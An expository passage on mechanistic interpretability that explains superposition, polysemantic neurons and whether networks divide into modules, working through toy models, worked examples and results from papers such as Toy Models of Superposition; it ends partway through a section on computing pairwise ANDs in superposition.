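# Superposition, polysemantic neurons and the search for modules in neural networks

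## What modules, features and superposition are

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear step. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights automatically, so no engineer decides what any one of them is for. A large language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, has billions of weights, and its developers cannot tell by reading them how it arrives at a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the weights and the activations, the numbers each layer produces as the network processes an input.

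*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose a function for each part, and test the proposal. If the first step divides the network badly, the later steps suffer, because the researcher has to explain parts that have no explanation of their own. The obvious divisions, into single neurons, whole layers or attention heads (the components of a language model that move information between words), have worked poorly. The review therefore treats how best to divide a network into its natural parts as an open question.

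The most useful way to divide a network would be into modules, parts that each do one job and that a person can study separately or remove with little effect on the other jobs. If a network consisted of modules, a person could learn how it does arithmetic without knowing how it handles French. An engineer could also remove an unwanted ability, such as giving advice on poisons, without rechecking everything else. Trained networks are often hard to divide this way. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than its layers have dimensions, so unrelated features share neurons and weights.

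### Definitions of a module

Researchers agree more on the value of modules than on what they are. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares modularity to artistic beauty, whose importance no one disputes although "nobody can say exactly what it means". Some definitions are based only on wiring. In *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025), neurons in a group are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to neurons outside it. A perfectly modular network then has a block-diagonal weight matrix, a table of weights whose nonzero entries all lie in separate blocks along the diagonal. Other definitions are based on what the parts do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examines how far a network's work divides into comprehensible sub-tasks, each done by a different group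 of neurons. A network can have modular wiring without modular function. In the networks studied in *Dynamics of specialization*, only an extreme separation of the wiring led to a separation of function.

A module, defined by function, is a part that does one job and can be removed without harming the others. Neuroscientists test for this with a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms job A and spares job B, while removing another part does the reverse. Both results are needed because one alone may only mean that job A is more fragile. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) apply this standard to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They complain that researchers usually rely on a proxy, which is whether individual neurons respond to one function more than to another.

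### Features, neurons and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French", but this definition is imprecise. In the influential *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three more specific ones. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so "cat plus car" qualifies as much as "cat" does. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding model may have discovered about chemistry that no chemist knows yet. They lean towards the third, which they call slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

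There is more agreement on the form that features usually take. A layer that holds $m$ numbers defines an $m$-dimensional activation space, in which each input puts the layer at one point. In most of the work on superposition a feature is a direction in this space. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors by which a network represents words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. If feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and the direction $w_i$, the activation vector is the sum

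$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d .$$

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer whose activation function, such as ReLU, acts on each coordinate separately. In a purely linear layer, one could apply any invertible linear transformation to the activations and undo it in the next layer's weights. The network would compute the same function with entirely different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to be meaningful. A coordinatewise ReLU breaks that symmetry and favors features that line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, but that this does not guarantee that features will line up with neurons.

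Features often do not line up with individual neurons. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of a polysemantic neuron that adds a causal condition. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must influence the network's behaviour on both.

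Superposition is a particular arrangement of directions. An $m$-dimensional space has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so a layer that represents more than $m$ features must let some of their directions overlap. The overlaps can be slight, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. They still have a price. Suppose all directions have length 1 and a later layer reads feature $i$ by projecting $h$ onto $w_i$. It gets

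$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The sum on the right is interference, the false signal that other active features produce in the readout of feature $i$.

Superposition causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, share a single dimension in opposite directions: $h = f_1 - f_2$. Estimating $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both estimates are 0. The total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Giving the dimension to $f_1$ alone and always guessing 0 for $f_2$ has an expected error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing reduces the error fiftyfold, from 0.01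 to 0.0002, and it gives a lower error for any $p$ between 0 and one half.

The nonlinear step is necessary here because the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues therefore count overlap as superposition only if a single decoder, from a specified set of allowed decoders, can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

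### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Writers on interpretability sometimes treat "polysemantic" and "in superposition" as synonyms. The first is an observation about neurons and the second is one hypothesis about its cause. A rotation shows the difference. Start with two features, each on its own coordinate, and turn the whole arrangement by 45 degrees:

$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

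Both coordinates now respond to both features, so a researcher who looks at one coordinate at a time would see only polysemantic units. But the feature directions are still perpendicular, and $(n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ returns $f_1$ exactly, whatever the value of $f_2$. The two features occupy two dimensions without interference.

ReLU makes such a rotation less convenient because it would set $n_1$ to zero whenever $f_2$ exceeded $f_1$. This again favors aligning features with individual neurons. The effect is weaker when features are sparse, because inputs where both features are active occur too rarely in training to separate them.

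Neurons can also appear polysemantic for other reasons. A layer that has to multiply $x$ by $y$ can use the identity $xy = \frac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$ and approximate the two squares with ReLUs. Every neuron involved then responds to both $x$ and $y$, even though the problem has only two dimensions and no crowding. Barez and colleagues also point out that a concept in a network need not have a natural human description, so a neuron that seems to fire on two unrelated things may be responding to one thing that the observer has no word for.

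This distinction affects how researchers can look for modules. If the features are only rotated, they line up with some set of perpendicular axes, and a researcher can in principle find their directions one by one, removing each from the activations before looking for the next. Elhage and colleagues note that this does not work under superposition, because other features lie partly along the same direction and removing it damages them too. Standard tools such as principal component analysis also fail under superposition, because they cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions. Counting polysemantic neurons does little to show whether a network's features are merely rotated or in superposition.

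### Two jobs in two hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand shows what superposition does to a division into jobs. It has four inputs, none of them ever negative. Job A should return $a_1 + 2a_2$, and job B should return $2b_1 + b_2$. Between inputs and outputs sit two linear hidden units (strictly speaking they are not neurons, since no activation function acts on them):

$$h_1 = a_1 - b_1, \qquad h_2 = a_2 - b_2,$$

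$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + 2h_2), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2h_1 - h_2).$$

Four features share two dimensions. Each hidden unit is polysemantic and carries one feature from each job, with opposite signs, like the pair $f_1 - f_2$ above.

If $a_1 = 0.8$, $a_2 = 0.3$ and both $b$'s are zero, then $h_1 = 0.8$ and $h_2 = 0.3$, so $A = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$. The sum for B is $-1.9$, which ReLU turns into 0. Both outputs are correct. The network is exact on every input that involves only one of the jobs.

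Now set $a_1 = 0.8$ and $b_2 = 0.5$, with the other two at zero. The correct answers are $A = 0.8$ and $B = 0.5$. The hidden units hold $0.8$ and $-0.5$, the sum for A is $0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$, the sum for B is $-1.6 + 0.5 = -1.1$, and both outputs are 0. The directions of $a_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular, so neither feature corrupts the other in storage. The damage happens at the readout: output A looks for $a_2$ along $h_2$, and there $b_2$ looks like a negative amount of $a_2$. Multiplying the two layers of weights together gives the total connection from each input to each output:

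| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Output B | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A network with perfectly separate jobs would have zeros in the upper right and lower left. The nonzero entries there are interference weights, apparent connections that exist only because feature directions overlap. They do no harm as long as the jobs rarely come up together. If each job comes up on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both come up on one in ten thousand.

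This layout helps the network but makes it harder to analyze. It keeps $a_1$ and $a_2$, which have to work together, at right angles, and puts the overlap between features with different jobs. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in trained toy models, where features that occur together often take perpendicular directions. If that holds more widely, superposition concentrates overlap between features that a modular description would put in separate modules.

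### What it could mean that superposition blocks decomposition

The case for treating superposition as a central obstacle comes mostly from Elhage and colleagues. They see the basic task of mechanistic interpretability as splitting activation space into components that a person can understand independently, which requires identifying the features first. They make the same argument about circuits, the sets of features and connections that together carry out one computation. In their view, earlier circuit analyses succeeded only because the weights joined neurons that were not polysemantic, and "we need to solve superposition for this to work in general". More recent work often treats this as settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists superposition and polysemanticity first among the field's fundamental challenges, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability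 with Localised Architectures* (2026) calls superposition a "persistent obstacle" for any approach that does not address it in the architecture.

Sharkey and colleagues are more guarded about the superposition hypothesis. They agree that superposition is a key reason older decomposition methods fell out of favour, but find it unclear whether the hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". They conclude that progress on decomposition needs conceptual clarity beyond the hypothesis.

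These statements are about features and circuits. Some people go further, from saying that nobody can read off a network's features to saying that nobody can separate the jobs it does. This second claim is about modules, and people who make it may mean quite different things.

The mildest claim is that superposition hides modules when their boundaries are drawn around neurons, and the two-unit network fits it. When both inputs to each job are 0.5, each job should return 1.5. Deleting $h_1$ lowers A to 1.0 and B to 0.5, and deleting $h_2$ does the reverse, so neither unit belongs to a single job. The jobs do separate in the coordinates $u = h_1 + 2h_2$ and $v = -2h_1 - h_2$. Setting $u$ to zero while holding $v$ fixed reduces A to zero and leaves B unchanged, and setting $v$ to zero while holding $u$ fixed does the opposite. This is a perfect double dissociation. Rotating the original axes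 could not have produced this separation, because the new axes are not perpendicular (the two outputs read the hidden layer along lines about 37 degrees apart).

A network without specialized neurons may still keep its jobs in separate subspaces, which are sets of directions that need not line up with neurons. Saha and colleagues build their study on this possibility and report several such cases. Even when one job's subspace can be removed cleanly, the jobs are not fully independent. On the mixed input above, both outputs were wrong before the removal and remain wrong after it.

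A stronger claim is that superposition hides the boundary between jobs from any division into separate subspaces. Suppose the example is changed so that each job must return both of its inputs: A returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, and B returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2)$. The network is still right whenever only one job is active, but each job now needs the whole plane. Removing any direction, by orthogonal or oblique projection, damages A and B equally on matching inputs. The jobs are still separate, because subtracting $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ from $h_1$ erases $a_1$ and leaves $b_1$ unchanged, provided the two are not active together. The boundary is clear in a list of the four features, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ on one side and $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the other, but it can't be found by dividing the plane into subspaces.

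The strongest claim is that the jobs share computation, so no boundary exists between them. A model that translates French and answers questions in French may well analyse the grammar once and use the result for both. A complete list of features would not separate the two jobs, because some features and connections would belong to both. Computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them, might produce similar overlap at a lower level. In the two-unit network, by contrast, the jobs share only storage, and each has its own ReLU.

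Removing things at successively finer levels would tell the three claims apart:

| What is true of the network | Removing groups of neurons | Removing subspaces | Removing single features or pieces of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only neuron boundaries are hidden | harms both jobs | separates the jobs | separates the jobs |
| Subspace boundaries are hidden too | harms both jobs | harms both jobs | separates the jobs |
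| No boundary exists | harms both jobs | harms both jobs | harms both jobs |

A result of "harms both jobs" can also mean that the researcher searched badly. A failure to separate the jobs is informative only if the same method succeeds on networks whose modules are known in advance. In the right-hand column, the researcher must also have found the true features. The table also doesn't show whether superposition is the cause. A plain rotation would produce the top row without any superposition. A shared grammar step would produce the bottom row even in a network with more dimensions than it needs.

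Training a wider network on the same jobs is a cleaner test of whether superposition keeps them from separating. With four hidden units instead of two, the example has room for two separate modules and no interference. If the jobs separate in the wider network, superposition was the obstacle; otherwise, something else is. This comparison is easy for toy networks but hard for language models. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models know about people who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that such a model reads). With so many features that rare, even the widest practical network may still be too crowded.

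## Small trained models that store more features than dimensions

Researchers don't know a language model's features, so they can't look up which ones share a dimension. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features themselves. They trained very small networks to store these features in fewer dimensions than there were features, then looked at where each one ended up. Later theory, including several papers from 2026, mostly analyzes the same model.

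### The storage model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$, written $w_i$, is the direction of feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network projects $h$ onto $w_i$, adds a learned constant $b_i$ (the bias) and applies ReLU. Because the network uses $W$ both to store features and to read them back, each feature has one unambiguous direction.

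Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by importance:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

The experimenters set the importance $I_i$ of each feature, because some features matter more to a task than others. Floppy ears, for example, matter more when a network has to tell dog breeds apart.

Without the final ReLU the network is linear, and superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt an older analysis of linear networks to write the loss, up to a constant, as

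$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2 .$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. With two equally important features in one dimension, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are single numbers, and the loss is $1 + (1-s)^2$, where $s = w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The loss reaches its minimum of 1 whenever $s = 1$, whether one feature takes the whole dimension or both share it. If one feature is even slightly more important, the loss is lowest when that feature takes the whole dimension. In general, a linear network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are.

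The final ReLU changes this by removing the error whenever an active feature pushes the readout of an inactive one below zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive errors. The remaining error comes mainly from inputs with several active features, which are rare when $p$ is small.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two independent features both have importance 1 and must share one dimension. As in the earlier example with features equal to 0 or 1, the network can store them in opposite directions as $h = x_1 - x_2$, which causes errors only when both are active. With $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The total squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller value, and it averages $1/3$ when both values are uniformly random between 0 and 1. Both features are active with probability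 $p^2$, so the expected squared error is $p^2/3$.

The alternative is to store $x_1$ perfectly and drop $x_2$. The best constant guess for $x_2$ is its mean, $p/2$, and the expected loss is its variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$. The two strategies have equal loss at $p = 4/7$, and sharing has the lower loss when $p$ is smaller. At $p = 0.05$, the loss is about 0.0008 for sharing and about 0.0160 for dropping a feature, roughly nineteen times as much.

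*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows that the same comparison applies to larger networks. It starts from a network that gives $m$ features a dimension each and drops the others. Adding another feature opposite an existing one lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $p$ and raises it by an amount proportional to $p^2$. If the features are rare and independent, a network without superposition is never the best one.

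Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying $p$ and the importance of the second feature. The second feature was either dropped, stored opposite the first or given the dimension to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes are sharp because each layout has its own loss curve, and the best layout changes where two curves cross. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found a further layout. When both features are dense and important, they point in nearly the same direction, and the network returns roughly their average for both. Returning the exact average gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as dropping one feature and guessing its mean.

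Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. Redwood's Kshitij Sachan also found that the boundaries move a lot when ReLU is replaced with a different activation function, so numbers such as $4/7$ shouldn't be assumed to hold in other networks.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions to represent five features of decreasing importance. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was nonzero with probability $p = 0.2$, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At $p = 0.1$, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

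### How features divide the space

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues compute its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1, so the sum measures how strongly the other features project onto the line of feature $i$. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a dropped feature scores 0. When two features form a pair pointing in opposite directions, each projects fully onto the other's line, so $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$.

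They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. One might expect the dimensionalities to slide gradually downward as the features become sparser. Instead they cluster at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a geometric shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
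| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Changes from one shape to another are abrupt. In a pentagon of equally sparse features, making one feature rarer lets the others move closer to it. When it is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature. A feature's dimensionality also jumps during training, and the loss drops at the same moment.

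The shapes are small even though the network has 30 dimensions, because the features split into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle in a plane and a pair pointing in opposite directions along the line perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle has $D_i = 2/3$ and each feature in the pair has $D_i = 1/2$, so the five values add up to 3, the number of dimensions. Features interfere only with others in their own group.

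Each of these groups has a subspace to itself, which may make it look like a module, but the features within a group are the ones that interfere with each other. When all features are independent and equally common, as in this experiment, nothing in the data determines which features share a group.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) looked for a reason behind the grouping. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, the dimensionalities added up to approximately $m$, the width of the hidden layer. They prove that if the sum is exactly $m$, every feature direction must be an eigenvector of the matrix $WW^\top$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. They give each feature a score that is never smaller than its dimensionality $D_i$, and these scores always add up to $m$. If the dimensionalities also add up to $m$, each $D_i$ must equal its feature's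 score, which is possible only if the feature direction is an eigenvector. Eigenvectors of $WW^\top$ with different stretching factors are perpendicular, so features with different factors cannot interfere. When features are very sparse, they fit this pattern less closely, and some spread over several groups.

Even when the sum is close to $m$, the theorem doesn't show that the network has split into small, separate groups. In a network made up entirely of opposite pairs, every direction has the same stretching factor, so the theorem puts all the features into one large group. The same happens if the directions are spread evenly over the whole space and every feature overlaps a little with every other.

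Larger networks may well look more like the evenly spread case. Guo and colleagues trained versions of the model with 10,000 features and predicted their behaviour by replacing the exact geometry with random noise, whose strength depends on the number of active features, the number of stored features and the width. The predictions closely match the trained networks, so the neat shapes aren't needed to explain the loss at that size. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that the shapes were partly peculiar to their small model.

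Guo and colleagues also revise the picture of abrupt change. In a narrow network the features divide into those with directions of ordinary length and those with lengths near zero, even though all of them are statistically identical. For a single feature, then, storage is still close to all or nothing. But the share of features that the network stores rises smoothly with its width, and it reaches 100 percent at a width of roughly

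$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E},$$

where $E = np$ is the average number of features active at once. With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, the formula gives about 265, up to a constant factor. Elhage and colleagues had already derived the same expression as a limit on storage from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements.

Even when a network has room to store every feature, it still has far more features than dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Beyond $m^*$, widening the network reduces the loss from this interference only in inverse proportion to the width. Guo and colleagues also find that when features differ in how common they are, the more common ones take up more of the space and have less interference, and the rarest are stored last. If language models behave the same way, the features behind their least-used abilities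 would be the most crowded.

### Features that occur together

Features in real data are rarely independent. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, appear together in pictures of animals. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with sets of features that are either all active or all inactive, though each active feature still takes its own random value. They also built sets in which at most one feature can be active at a time.

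The calculation for two features suggests what to expect. An opposite pair causes errors only when both features are active. The chance of that is $p^2$ for independent features, $p$ for features that always occur together and zero for features that never do. The expected costs in one dimension, with equal importance and each feature active with probability $p$, are:

| Layout | Independent | Always together | Never together |
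|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | $p^2/3$ | $p/3$ | $0$ |
| Same direction, outputs averaged | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p/12$ | $p/3$ |
| One feature dropped | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p/3 - p^2/4$ |

Features that never occur together can share a dimension without interfering with each other. For features that always occur together, the best layout gives each its own dimension. If there is no room for that, merging them is next best, and placing them in opposite directions is worst.

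The trained networks follow this pattern. With two linked pairs in two dimensions, the partners in each pair take perpendicular directions, and features from different pairs overlap. With two mutually exclusive pairs, the partners point in opposite directions. With three linked pairs in two dimensions, there isn't enough room for right angles, and the partners lie side by side. As the features become denser, the pairs merge one after another, with a single direction representing both partners in each merged pair. No pair has merged when $p$ is below about 0.05, and all three have merged once it is above about 0.25.

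Another experiment placed two linked sets of three features in three dimensions. After training, the six directions usually pointed to the corners of an octahedron, forming three perpendicular pairs of opposites. Each pair joined a feature from one set to a feature from the other. The losses in the table explain why. Three mixed pairs have a total loss of $3 \times p^2/3 = p^2$. If two features from the same set pair up, the third has to pair with a feature from the other set, which leaves that set's remaining two features to pair with each other. The total loss is then $2p/3 + p^2/3$. At $p = 0.05$, the loss is 0.0025 for the mixed arrangement and about 0.034 for the other.

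Six features can form three pairs in 15 ways, and 6 of those have only mixed pairs, so chance could easily have produced this outcome in a single run. Elhage and colleagues provide more convincing evidence in a larger experiment, where they trained a network with two linked sets of ten features and a hidden layer of ten dimensions. Within each set, the directions came out nearly perpendicular. Ten perpendicular directions fill a ten-dimensional space, so nearly all the overlap in that network is between the two sets.

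This makes modules hard to find in the hidden layer. Suppose one set contains the animal features and the other the building features, so a person would treat each set as a module. The animal features span the entire hidden layer, as do the building features, so removing the animal subspace removes everything. Removing only the direction for fur also damages any building features that overlap with it. As in the modified two-job example earlier, no division of the space into subspaces separates the two sets.

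In general, features can share dimensions with the least interference when they rarely occur together, which is often true of features that serve different jobs. Superposition will therefore tend to mix features that a person would put in separate modules.

However, features that do the same job don't always occur together. A module that recognizes the day of the week might have seven features, with only one active at a time. These features could share dimensions with little interference, and the overlap would stay inside the module. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network may reuse dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra merely to save space, whereas the days of the week may share a subspace because their order matters. Removing the overlap would help in the first case but destroy information in the second.

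Also, the storage model only has to return its inputs, so the sets of features stand in for modules without computing anything. The newer theory adds little here because Guo and colleagues treat correlations only in a form that makes all features interchangeable, which rules out separate sets. So the result that matters most for modules still rests mainly on small experiments from 2022.

### Studying one domain at a time

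On pictures of animals alone, the building features are inactive, and the ten animal features do not interfere with one another because their directions are perpendicular. A researcher could then treat the network as if it had no superposition and use standard tools such as principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues point this out and say it could be a powerful result if it held in real networks.

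They nevertheless conclude that "Local bases are not enough", because they want to make claims about a model's safety, and such claims have to hold for all inputs, including those unlike any in its training data. A researcher who had studied only animal pictures might correctly label one direction "fur". On a picture of a building, the same direction could carry information about windows, and on a picture with both, the two would interfere. The researcher could not learn this from the animal pictures alone. An account of how the network handles animals could still be useful to someone interested only in that domain.

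An attacker can also exploit interference by combining many small overlaps between features that would seldom add up by chance. Elhage and colleagues searched for the small changes to the input that would do the most harm, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

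In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) simplify the model so that each feature is either 0 or 1. They prove how many features can be active at once, in typical and worst cases, with the network's output still correctly identifying them. If the features are active at random, suitable directions allow up to about $m/\log n$. If the output must be correct for every possible combination, the limit is about $\sqrt m$ for the best-spread directions they analyze.

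A rough calculation explains these limits. When there are many more features than dimensions, two well-spread directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt m$. If $k$ active features all push an inactive feature's readout the same way, the false signal is about $k/\sqrt m$, which is as large as a real one when $k$ reaches $\sqrt m$. If they push in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{k/m}$, which stays small until $k$ approaches $m$. The logarithm arises because many readouts all have to be right at once. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, and ignoring constant factors, the limit is about 700 active features in the random case and 100 in the worst case, which is the limit that applies to a guarantee that a network will never do something.

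A researcher who knows the feature directions need not be bound by the limit on the network's own readout, and could in principle identify the active features in inputs that the network gets wrong. Shi and colleagues report in their survey that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination. More powerful sparse optimization methods can succeed with a width that is linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

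### Neurons that share without a shortage

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that each coordinate had its own activation function. The network had ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 copies and kept the one with the lowest loss. When $p$ was above about 0.5, each neuron served one feature and the network dropped the other features. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 0.04, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every pair is used, each neuron serves four features.

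Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can therefore exist in the same layer, and the most important features are the most likely to have a neuron to themselves. This version of the model is limited, though, because returning the inputs doesn't require a hidden ReLU. If the network has hidden biases, it learns to keep its neurons in the range where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which does require the ReLU, and again found polysemantic neurons when features were sparse.

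In all these networks, features share neurons because there are more features than neurons. Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What causes polysemanticity?* (2023) that sharing can also happen by accident, which they call incidental polysemanticity. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) summarizes their result as showing that a network's random initial weights can make its neurons polysemantic even when it has enough capacity. This isn't superposition as defined so far, because the layer has more dimensions than it needs.

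Such accidents could easily happen. Suppose a network has 100 features and 1,000 neurons, and at the start of training each feature is strongest on one neuron chosen at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will. If training then strengthens each feature's strongest connection, those pairs will keep sharing a neuron even though at least 900 neurons are free.

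Accidental sharing makes it harder to interpret the test of training a wider network on the same jobs. Once there are as many neurons as features, there is no longer a shortage of neurons, but in the example above, doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of accidental pairs. If some neurons in a wide network still serve two unrelated jobs, this may be only because of where the jobs' features happened to start.

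Training the same network several times from different random weights could help separate the two causes, because accidental pairs should change from one run to the next. Elhage and colleagues considered using such changes to detect polysemantic neurons, but noted that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share a neuron. Features that rarely occur together could therefore share a neuron in run after run, and a researcher might mistake the recurring pair for a single meaningful unit.

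## Proofs and constructions for computing with shared neurons

A module has to compute something from its inputs, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. If whole computations can share neurons, a network could contain many modules even if no neuron belongs to just one of them.

The storage model can't show whether this is possible, because its output has a separate ReLU for every feature. A layer in the middle of a large network has to compute more functions than it has neurons, and both the features it receives and the results it passes on are in superposition.

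### Absolute values with forty neurons

Elhage and colleagues took a first step by training networks to compute absolute values. The inputs were like those of the storage model, except that active features could take any value between −1 and 1. A network can compute absolute values exactly with two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The network trained with three features and six neurons found this solution.

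They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features if each used two neurons of its own. Each feature was four fifths as important as the one before it. Much as in the network with ten features and five neurons, sharing appeared once features were sparse enough, and it affected the most important features least. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and small weights for several secondary features, so their strongest activations nearly all came from one feature and their weaker ones from many.

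Elhage and colleagues worked out how one of these networks shares neurons. The difficulty is that when two features share a neuron, both of their outputs receive its signal, whichever feature caused it. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ share the neuron

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(2a - \tfrac{1}{2}b\right),$$

and the output for $a$ reads $\frac{1}{2}h$ while the output for $b$ reads $2h$. If only $b$ is active, at $-0.6$, then $h = 0.3$. The output for $b$ gets the correct value, 0.6, and the output for $a$ gets a small false signal of 0.15. If only $a$ is active, at $0.6$, then $h = 1.2$. The output for $a$ is again correct, but the output for $b$ gets a false signal of 2.4.

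The network handles this large error with a second neuron, which responds when $a$ is positive and pushes the output for $b$ below zero. The final ReLU then sets that output to 0, which is correct unless $b$ is also active. In this simplified version, a researcher who looked at what the second neuron responds to would assign it to $a$, but deleting it would damage only the output for $b$.

The experiment shows that training can produce shared computation, but only the hidden layer has more features than neurons. Each of the 100 inputs has its own coordinate, and each of the 100 outputs has its own ReLU. Elhage and colleagues also couldn't measure how much the sharing helped, because making features sparser changes the task.

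### The AND of every pair

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks whose inputs and outputs can also be in superposition. The $n$ features are binary, and at most $k$ are active at once. For every pair of features, the network must compute the logical AND, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise.

One neuron can compute one AND exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair this way takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, they average the outputs of the neurons that take input from both features.

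For example, take 10,000 neurons and connect each one to each of the 1,000 features with probability 0.05. On average, 25 neurons take input from both feature 1 and feature 2. About one in twenty of those also takes input from feature 3. The readout for the pair (1, 2) then averages:

| Active features | Correct answer | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.05 |
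| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.0025 |

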